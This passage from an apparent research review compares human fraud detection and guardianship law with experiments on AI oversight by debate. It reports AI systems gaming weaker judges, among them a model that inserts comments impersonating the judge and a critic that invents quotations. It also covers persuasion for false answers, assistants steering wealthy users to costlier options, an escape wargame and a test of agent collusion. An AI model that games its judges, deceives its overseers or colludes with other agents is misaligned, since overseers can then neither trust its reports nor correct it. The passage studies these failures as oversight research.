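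The evidence on whether competition reduces fraud is mixed. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) uses data from the German Automobile Association's undercover checks of garages. Garages that faced more competition had less incentive to cheat, while those in financial trouble or with little concern for their reputation overcharged more. This was not a randomised experiment, so the garages may have differed in other ways. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment with significantly more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed.

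Both findings can be right. Competition gives sellers a reason to protect their reputations, but it can also push the price below the cost of honest work. This happened with audits in Gujarat, where a plant could buy a report for less than it cost to take the readings. If the heir awards inspections to the lowest bidder, she may get an auditor who never visits the factory.

### Pardons in the laboratory

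Researchers can study the effects of pardoning the first colluder to confess more easily in a laboratory than in a company, because in a laboratory they can see every secret agreement. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni, Sven-Olof Fridolfsson, Chloé Le Coq and Giancarlo Spagnolo had participants play rival firms that set prices over repeated rounds. The players could form a cartel by discussing prices. They risked a fine if an investigation caught them, and either member could report the cartel.

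Fines without leniency made cartels rarer, but those that did form charged higher prices. Players were willing to report a cartel and pay the fine to punish a partner who had undercut them, and this threat helped hold the agreement together. Letting the first player to report go free deterred more cartels, but the remaining cartels became more stable. Players reported cartels systematically, and prices fell, only when informers received a reward as well as immunity.

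A later experiment by the same four researchers, *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), separated the fear of being caught by investigators from that of being reported by a partner. With leniency in place, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even when an investigation had no chance of uncovering them. Players avoided cartels because they expected their partner to confess first. The heir could therefore deter some collusion that she would never have discovered herself.

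But the players were strangers in a laboratory, whereas the heir's finance chief and factory manager may have protected each other for years. The laboratory's computers also recorded every agreement, so nobody could get immunity or a reward by reporting one that never existed.

### Evidence the agents did not control

Every one of these experiments used a measurement that the supervised people could not alter. The colleges took their own samples in Gujarat, and engineers dug up the roads in Java. The researchers who sent out the patient and the broken computers knew beforehand what was wrong with them. Without such measurements, the researchers could not have told fraud from honest work, so experiments of this kind can only cover tasks that somebody can check. They do not estimate how much agents cheat, or which remedies work, on tasks that nobody can check.

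A supervisor may not need much expertise when a second measurement exists. The Gujarat regulator could catch a false reading by comparing two numbers, and an eight-year-old heir could do the same if an outside laboratory retested one brake in five. But she would have to know what the laboratory should test. Olken needed engineers to decide what to measure, and test roads to learn how much waste was normal. There may be no second measurement for some of the heir's decisions, such as whether to close a factory or trust a ten-year business plan.

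Olken's measurements were also more reliable because nobody told the villages about the engineering survey until the surveyors arrived, so builders had no reason to prepare for it. If the government dug up every new road, dishonest builders could learn where the engineers usually dug and put the stone there. Employees who understand the heir's tests better than she does could likewise learn to game any test she repeats.

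## Records of company fraud and of guardians who managed others' money

Most evidence about concealment in ordinary organisations comes from frauds that somebody eventually uncovered. The largest collection belongs to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Fraud examiners each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

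### How frauds come to light

Tips exposed 43% of these frauds. Internal auditors found 15%, managers' reviews 13%, and external auditors only about 2%, while 1% came to light through confessions. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so an employee's tip exposed about one fraud in four. Most of the other tips came from customers and vendors.

The typical fraud ran for 12 months before detection. Organisations caught a third of the frauds within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. The 5% that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.1 million. Frauds by ordinary employees typically lasted 8 months, while those by owners and executives typically lasted 23 months.

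About half the cases involved more than one person.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Groups took money faster than lone thieves, but their frauds lasted no longer. ACFE suggests that people working together can get around controls more easily. If one employee approves invoices and another pays them, neither can steal much alone, but together they can pay for stone that never arrives. Part of the difference may also arise because corruption and false accounting involve groups more often than other frauds do and cost more.

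The survey includes only detected frauds whose investigations ended with a likely culprit. It leaves out groups that kept their secret, so the equal durations do not show that groups are as easy to catch as individuals. The figure for tips has the same gap, because it excludes frauds that only a tip could have exposed and that nobody reported. An heir can learn from the survey how other organisations caught thieves, but she cannot use it to estimate her own chance of catching one.

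### Estimating the frauds nobody catches

To estimate how much fraud stays hidden, researchers need a period when people suddenly looked for it much harder than usual. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001. One client was the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke that autumn. The others soon had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing another such fraud. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also examined these companies more closely.

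Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients, which had come under extra scrutiny, with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, the difference in exposure rates shows how much fraud ordinary scrutiny misses. For example, if fraud was exposed at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the other companies, ordinary scrutiny catches one fraud in three. Their best estimate is that ordinary scrutiny catches 33% of frauds, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. This implies that about one large public company in ten commits securities fraud in an average year.

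Before the collapse, Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies on eight measures of misconduct. The second assumption is less likely to hold exactly, but if some frauds at the former clients stayed hidden, ordinary scrutiny catches even less than a third of frauds. The estimate could also be too low, because a new auditor who wanted to blame any trouble on the old one might have treated borderline accounting as a misstatement.

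The result also varies with the definition of fraud. It is 29% for securities frauds that auditors exposed, of which there were only 21, and 52% for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, took action. Nearly all the securities cases ended in settlements, so they remain allegations. From 2004 to 2006, after the suspicion had faded, the rates of detected fraud among former Andersen clients and other companies did not differ significantly. If the extra scrutiny had merely exposed frauds sooner, the former Andersen clients should have had fewer left to find.

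### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

The same three economists had earlier traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) read about 800 news articles per case. Employees exposed the alleged fraud first in 17% of cases, the media and industry-specific regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10%, the SEC in 7% and shareholders in 3%. When the economists gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

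Shareholders had the most money at stake but exposed very little fraud. Employees often had much less to gain, but they came across the evidence at work, while shareholders would have had to search for it.

People who exposed fraud often suffered for it. Employees stayed anonymous in 45% of the cases they exposed. Among those who gave their names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties as a result. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who stayed silent. The same pressure distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. Journalists who broke a fraud story, however, were more likely than comparable colleagues to move to a better job.

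Money made employees more willing to report. In the United States, a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. Industries differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for several of those differences. The gap is also consistent with the effect of rewards in the laboratory cartels.

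### Wirecard

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, joined Germany's main share index in 2018 and collapsed in June 2020. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) calls the case the largest fraud in Germany since 1945. Moechel's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (2026) puts the damage at about 24 billion euros.

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. It said that in some countries partner firms did the processing and passed on a share of the income. Prosecutors allege that executives invented this business and booked billions of euros in fictitious revenue, mainly through three partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Fictitious revenue produces no cash, so the executives would also have had to explain where the money was. Wirecard reported that trustees were holding it in Asian bank accounts, which supposedly contained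 €1.9 billion by the end of 2019.

The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly about the money Wirecard claimed to have there, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the company and a trustee.

In 2018, finance staff at Wirecard in Singapore told Pav Gill, a company lawyer there, about suspected forgery. Gill started an internal investigation and has said that senior managers then forced him out. He kept copies of the files, which reached Dan McCrum, a Financial Times reporter who had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. The newspaper published the allegations in January 2019.

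BaFin, the German financial regulator, treated the reports mainly as a possible attempt to manipulate the share price. In February 2019 it banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint that named two of the newspaper's journalists. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in 2020, after the company failed.

In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal documents that listed customers of the partner in Dubai. Many of those customers told the newspaper they had never heard of the partner. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that the disputed revenue existed. Two months later, two banks in the Philippines said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents listing its deposits with them were false.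 EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and within days Wirecard filed for insolvency.

Without understanding card payments, an heir could have asked the bank whether it held the money. To trust the answer, she would have needed to find the bank's address herself and receive the reply directly from the bank, because the finance chief could fake the reply if he supplied the address or carried the letter.

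Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, denies the charges. He maintains that the business was real and that Jan Marsalek, a fellow board member, and others diverted its profits without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no evidence of either the business or the diversion. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* reports that Marsalek is still a fugitive and that 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing. After more than 300 days of hearings, the court expects to give its verdict on 14 January 2027.

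Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary and is also on trial, has confirmed the main points of the indictment. He came forward only after the collapse, when the scheme could no longer protect him. Bloch and Kranton's model of cover-ups predicts this kind of delay.

### What the law gives a child with property

The law treats a child as unable to supervise the person who manages her money. In the United States, if a child receives a sizable inheritance outside a trust, a court usually appoints an adult to manage it. States call this person a conservator or a guardian of the property. The guardian must give the court a list of the child's property and then regular accounts of money received and spent.

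A judge can also order the guardian to put money in a restricted account, from which the bank will pay nothing without a court order. For property outside such an account, the judge can require a bond, which is an insurer's promise to repay the child if the guardian steals. An insurer that has to pay will try to recover the money from the guardian, so it has its own reason to check the guardian's finances before issuing the bond. A model law that the Uniform Law Commission published in 2017 sets the usual bond at the value of the property plus a year's income, less whatever the guardian cannot withdraw or sell without a court order. For an estate of $500,000 that earns $20,000 a year, with $400,000 in a restricted account, the bond would be $120,000.

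These protections suit savings better than a business. No insurer could cover a trillion dollars. A factory could not operate if a judge had to approve every payment, so the heir's guardian would need wide discretion.

The duty of loyalty limits that discretion without requiring the judge to understand the business. A guardian who wants to buy the child's property, or sell her his own, must ask the court first. If he does not, the court can cancel the deal. Under the strictest version of the rule, which applies to trustees, it can do so even if the price was fair. The judge therefore has to establish only who was on each side of the sale, which is much easier than valuing a brake factory. The rule does not protect the child from a guardian who is honest but incompetent.

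The court can also appoint a lawyer for the child, or a guardian *ad litem*, who investigates and reports on her interests in a particular case. The child in Cotra's story has no such independent adult. When the child comes of age, she can demand a full account and sue for any missing money.

By the time a child is old enough to check the accounts, the money may be gone. Jackie Coogan, a child film star of the 1920s, earned several million dollars, and his mother and stepfather spent most of it. He sued them in 1938 and received about $126,000. California passed a law to protect child performers the next year, but it had large gaps. Since 2000, employers there have had to pay 15% of a child performer's gross earnings directly into a restricted trust. That 15% no longer passes through the parents' hands, so its safety does not depend on their honesty.

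### Courts that did not look

Legal safeguards did little for many Native American children in Oklahoma who owned land with oil beneath it. In 1908 Congress gave the state's county courts authority over the children's estates, and judges often appointed local businessmen as guardians. *Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians*, a 1924 investigation by Gertrude Bonnin, Charles Fabens and Matthew Sniffen, describes Ledcie Stechi, a seven-year-old Choctaw girl with valuable oil land. She lived in poverty with her grandmother on a small monthly allowance from her guardian, a banker, and died in 1923. A court was supposed to supervise him, but the investigators found that judges, lawyers and guardians in the region were profiting from such estates together.

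Modern official reviews mostly concern older adults, whose guardians answer to similar courts and rules. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. In 6 of the cases, courts had not screened the guardian adequately, and some had appointed people with criminal convictions or serious money problems. In 12, courts had failed to supervise the guardian once appointed. In 11, courts and federal agencies had not shared what they knew, which allowed abusive guardians to continue.

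The GAO also tested how guardians are screened. Its investigators invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. The applicants obtained certification as guardians, or met the requirements for it, in all four states where they applied, and nobody checked the credit history or the Social Security number.

The GAO picked its 20 cases because abuse had occurred, so they show how supervision fails but not how often. In 2016 it reported that nobody knew the extent of abuse by guardians, because courts lacked the data. Some courts could not say how many guardianships they were supervising. No event like the Andersen collapse has led outsiders to examine a large group of guardians at once, so the share of abuse that goes undetected remains unknown.

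### What exposure depended on

Fraud came to light most readily when someone who knew about it had a reason to report it that the culprits could not take away. Gill had already lost his job, and health-care employees could hope for a share of the money. A guardian's victim may depend on relatives to speak up for them. In Nevada, families complained for years about April Parks, a private guardian who controlled the affairs of many older people. The state investigated after local journalists took up the complaints, and in 2019 a judge sentenced Parks to between 16 and 40 years in prison.

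An informant also needs a safe person to tell. Among whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel, 32% first went to their direct supervisor, according to ACFE, though the supervisor may be the thief. Organisations with a hotline or similar channel had a median loss of $100,000 and detected fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Organisations that set up hotlines probably take other precautions too, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference.

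A tip is easier to confirm when the culprits don't control every record. In the examiners' cases, 39% of schemes involved forged paper documents, and only 11% involved no concealment. A guardian's yearly account has the same weakness as Wirecard's screenshots if the court never compares it with the bank's own statement. If a judge asks the bank, the guardian needs an accomplice there to hide a fraud.

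Good evidence achieves little if the person who receives it will not act. BaFin had Gill's allegations for more than a year before Wirecard failed. Companies may also fail to act when the culprits are senior. Organisations in the survey dismissed 75% of the ordinary employees who had committed fraud but only 52% of the owners and executives. They gave no internal punishment to 12% of the owners and executives, compared with 2% of the employees. An heir whose finance chief is stealing therefore needs a court, or someone else outside the company, who can freeze the accounts without the finance chief's consent.

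## Experiments in which weaker judges hear stronger AI systems argue

Debate would let the heir use one executive's knowledge to check another's. Since 2022, researchers have tested the idea by having people or weaker AI models judge arguments from better-informed advisers.

In the standard test, the judge chooses between two answers to a question, and the experimenters know which is right. The advisers have information or skill that the judge lacks. In one condition, two advisers argue for opposite answers. In another, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer. Some studies also have judges answer without advice. The experimenters then compare how often judges get the answer right in each condition.

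Comparing debate with a single adviser is often a weak test of debate, because experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser then does no better than a coin toss. A real adviser with no reason to lie would be right more often. For debate to be useful, judges who hear it must also do better than judges who answer alone.

### From hidden texts to gaps in skill

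The first experiments used hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts that the judges had not fully read. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help. In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), adding a round of counter-arguments didn't help either.

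Later experiments had more success. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used skilled human debaters, hired for the study, and judges who couldn't read the text. The judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a single adviser. Many of the errors with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% when they answered without the text or any arguments.

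In these experiments, a debater could help just by telling the judge what the hidden text said. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. In those tasks the judge, a weaker AI model, could see the whole problem but was worse than the debaters at solving it. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who was randomly assigned an answer to defend. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but on the other tasks the results of that comparison were mixed.

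The heir faces both kinds of gap. If the finance chief is hiding a memo from her, a rival who has read it can quote it to her. In a dispute about metal fatigue, she may have all the documents and still not understand them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most of the positive results for debate come from experiments that hide material from the judge, so they are better evidence that debate would help with the memo than with the metal fatigue.

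People can sometimes benefit from one unreliable adviser too. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an error-prone AI assistant did better than either the assistant or people working alone. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) reanalysed earlier work of this kind and suggested that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This approach stops working as supervision once the model knows more than they do about everything.

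### How the size of the gap matters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games for every one it loses. They had AI models of different strengths play four different games, with one side trying to defeat oversight and the other trying to maintain it, and fitted lines relating a model's skill in each game to its general rating.

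They used these lines to calculate the chance that an overseer could control a system rated 400 points higher, adding intermediate models as a chain of overseers where that helped.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
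| Wargame | Stop an AI system escaping from a company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, largely because a judge can get 50% by guessing, while random play almost never wins the other games. At this gap, listening to the debate is estimated to add less than two percentage points to what the judge would get by guessing. The chances of success fall further as the gap widens.

The measurements behind the estimate were more encouraging. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges chose better, but more capable debaters did not defeat the judge more often. In the code game, however, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did. All these estimates rely on a public ranking of chatbots to measure ability, and the models played deceptive roles because they were instructed to.

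*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* also compared debate with a single adviser. Agents showed a judge small sections of an image to support their claims about what it contained. As the agents grew more capable and the judge stayed the same, the judge's accuracy fell with a single adviser but stayed flat with debate. However, debate did only slightly better than having the judge combine its own verdicts on random parts of the image.

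The gap between the critic and the judge may matter more than overall ability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), judges could see the whole task. One copy of a stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer without a critic. Neither copy had to defend an answer it considered wrong, so the comparison with a single adviser was fairer than in most earlier studies.

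| Task | Stronger model / judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points |

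The gains are on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In each of the first two pairs, the critic and judge differ by about nine points in solving ability, yet the critic helped only in the first. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. Because there were only five pairs, and the two conditions were always present or absent together, the experiment cannot show which matters more.

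The critic mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points in the pairs that benefited. A single written criticism produced almost all the gain, and further rounds added nothing measurable. An heir could therefore skip the long argument and ask a second engineer for one specific fault that she can test. This helps only if the engineer is better than the heir at recognising a bad brake, and if the heir runs the test.

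### Judges who start with the wrong belief

The heir may already have an opinion when the advisers begin to argue. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change as judges. Either two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued for and against a factual claim, or one copy argued alone. The judges could ask questions. Debate improved their accuracy by 4 to 10% compared with a single adviser.

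*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested less familiar subjects with a newer model. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. People chose a statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

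The debate result is statistically significant but modest. Accuracy would also have risen from 41.3% to about 50% if people had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when groups of people read a debate and voted, with more weight for confident votes. Group discussion after the debate added nothing, so the heir might do better to ask several people for separate verdicts than to have them discuss the debate together.

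Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the stronger judges showed no significant change because they already knew most of the answers. When Carro and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to hold false beliefs about the subject, debate lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 16.7% to 5.6% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%.

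Panels of AI judges also handled disagreement worse when all the members were copies of one model than when the panel mixed models and personas. In panels of seven copies, judges in a minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time during discussion, while judges in a minority with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%.

### Training against a critic

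The experiments above mostly tested finished models. Developers also want to use judges during training, when an AI system can adapt to whatever the judge rewards. The system may then learn to raise its score without doing the task better, like the factory manager who pads his output figures. This is called reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge. When there was no critic, the model being trained soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

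In the other condition, the same model also learned to criticise the solutions, and it received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected them. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the experimenters trained the model directly against the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This matters more than the higher peak because developers without an answer key can't see when a collapse begins, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

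The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to attack them because attacks earned a higher reward. When the experimenters weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

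A judge can be fooled even if nobody trains the solver against it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had models write solutions to programming problems and selected the ones that judges liked best out of 16. The judges often approved solutions that failed the tests. Writing its own solution first made a judge more accurate if it could solve the problem, but made the weakest judge less accurate. Similarly, an heir who tried to calculate the stress on a brake before hearing from her engineers might become attached to a wrong figure.

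### How well AI systems persuade people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after the conversation. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the subjects and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth study, a conversation with an AI system raised donations to Save the Children by an average of 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

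The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the experimenters limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but accurate and inaccurate claims had about equal effects. People could barely tell which persuaders were making more false claims.

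Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This may not help the heir, who has to decide about the brakes the same afternoon.

These conversations differ from debate in that the policy questions had no agreed right answer and nobody argued the other side. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model won 51.2% of its formal debates against human experts and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. The two studies also used different models, raters and formats, so the presence of an opponent may not explain the whole difference in their results. Still, these studies and Kenton and colleagues' training experiment give the heir reason to let someone reply and to limit how much each side can write.

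### Does persuasive skill favour the truth?

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that if AI systems can persuade people both for and against the same claim, their success can't depend much on whether the claim is true. They might still persuade people more often when arguing for the true side. Debate relies on this, because a judge gains nothing from hearing both sides if skill at arguing helps a liar as much as an honest debater.

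In several debate experiments, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. Michael and colleagues found this when they replaced AI debaters with more skilled human ones, whereas a more skilled single adviser made judges less accurate. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges also became more accurate as the AI debaters got better at winning. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) repeatedly selected the debating instructions that won most often and found the same pattern, although it calls this relatively weak evidence about debate between ideal players. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests a possible reason: an AI system that is usually right would argue less well for the wrong answer.

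The evidence from single advisers is less favourable. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that the AI models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 both beat paid human persuaders at leading people to wrong answers. Their advantage was less consistent when they argued for correct answers.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. People answered a question and then discussed it with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer when it differed from their own.

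| Adviser and starting confidence | Adviser argued for the truth | Adviser argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| AI, person unsure | 76% | 82% |
| AI, person confident, first conversation | 84% | 57% |
| AI, person confident, last conversation | 78% | 63% |
| Human, person confident, last conversation | 65% | 33% |

People who were unsure showed no tendency to favour the truth. Those who were confident did, perhaps because they knew enough to notice a bad argument, though the 15-point difference in the third row falls just short of statistical significance. In that experiment, people began with half their answers right. If an adviser argues for the truth half the time, the last two rows imply that people end up right about 58% of the time after talking to the AI and 66% after talking to another person, even though the AI was more persuasive.

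An adviser's track record helped people only when they could find out whether its past advice had been right. In one experiment, people answered questions correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI then argued against their answers. Among those who had learned the correct answer after each of four earlier conversations, 67% followed an adviser that had been right every time and 21% followed one that had been wrong every time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even people who recognised that an adviser was often wrong could not tell whether it was mistaken or deliberately misleading them.

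Together, these experiments suggest that skill at arguing is more likely to help a judge reach the truth when another skilled party can answer. An heir who listens to only one brilliant adviser about something she doesn't understand has little protection, and hiring a more persuasive one could make things worse. But opposition doesn't guarantee that she will reach the truth, as the case of the critic that invented quotations shows.

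### Opponents who have to oppose

Nearly all these experiments exclude collusion by design. The experimenters assign the debaters opposite answers, or reward one for defeating the other. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the solver, but neither had anything to gain from deceiving the judge together. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might collaborate against the judge, but leave this out of their model. The results therefore apply to an heir who already has two executives willing to expose each other. Testing whether AI agents would do so requires different experiments.

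In Carro and colleagues' debates, assigning sides also guaranteed that one copy of Claude argued for the correct statement, whatever it would have concluded by itself. Outside the laboratory, two copies of a model may share the same mistake, and then neither has any reason to raise it. If the heir orders one executive to argue for shipping the brakes and another to argue for scrapping them, neither will tell her that the real fault is in the steering.

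Like the field experiments with auditors, these tests can use only questions whose answers someone can verify, because the experimenters have to score the judges. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics for this reason, and they expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect on subjective questions. Most of the debates are also short, which leaves little room for obfuscated arguments.

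Developers have so far provided little evidence from real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar oversight method in production.

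## Experiments in which AI agents check one another

The simplest experiments on whether AI agents serve their principals involve a single agent whose principal is its user. *Et Tu, Brute?*, a September 2026 study, tested 13 models as personal assistants. The researchers wrote profiles and email inboxes for 32 imaginary users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health and other respects. Each user's request, which might mention a meeting in Chicago, gave no hint of income. The assistant then recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes.

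Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The gaps were largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. For GPT-5.5 they were $92 and $122. A rich traveller may well want a better seat, so these gaps alone don't show that the assistants served anyone badly.

The gap that remained when users asked for the cheapest flight is harder to defend. For these requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The assistants rarely mentioned weighing anything besides price.

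Setting a price limit in dollars worked better than using the word "cheapest", and almost closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding the user's finances also removed most of the gap. Hiding the user's job did not, and GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew by 40%, perhaps because the model relied more on the financial details it could still see.

A user could catch this by sorting the list of flights by price. An heir whose finance chief recommends buying a factory has no such list, so she might ask a second agent to check the first.

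### Two agents and a rule they cannot satisfy

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang studied this kind of checking in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten rounds. In each round, both do a task of their own, such as looking for a bug in a program, then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of what the other did. A log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but an agent's messages in a round can total only about 1,000. The complete log never arrives, so under the rules both agents must reject.

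The reward favours accepting unseen work. Each verdict earns both agents 10 points if it matches the true quality of the work, whatever evidence the judging agent had. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *PROVE* that Qwen3.6-27B, which gets 87% of its own tasks right, would earn an average of 8.7 points for accepting unseen work and 1.3 for rejecting it. After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts were right and write private notes to keep for later rounds. An agent that obeys the rule by rejecting unseen work therefore usually learns that its verdict was wrong.

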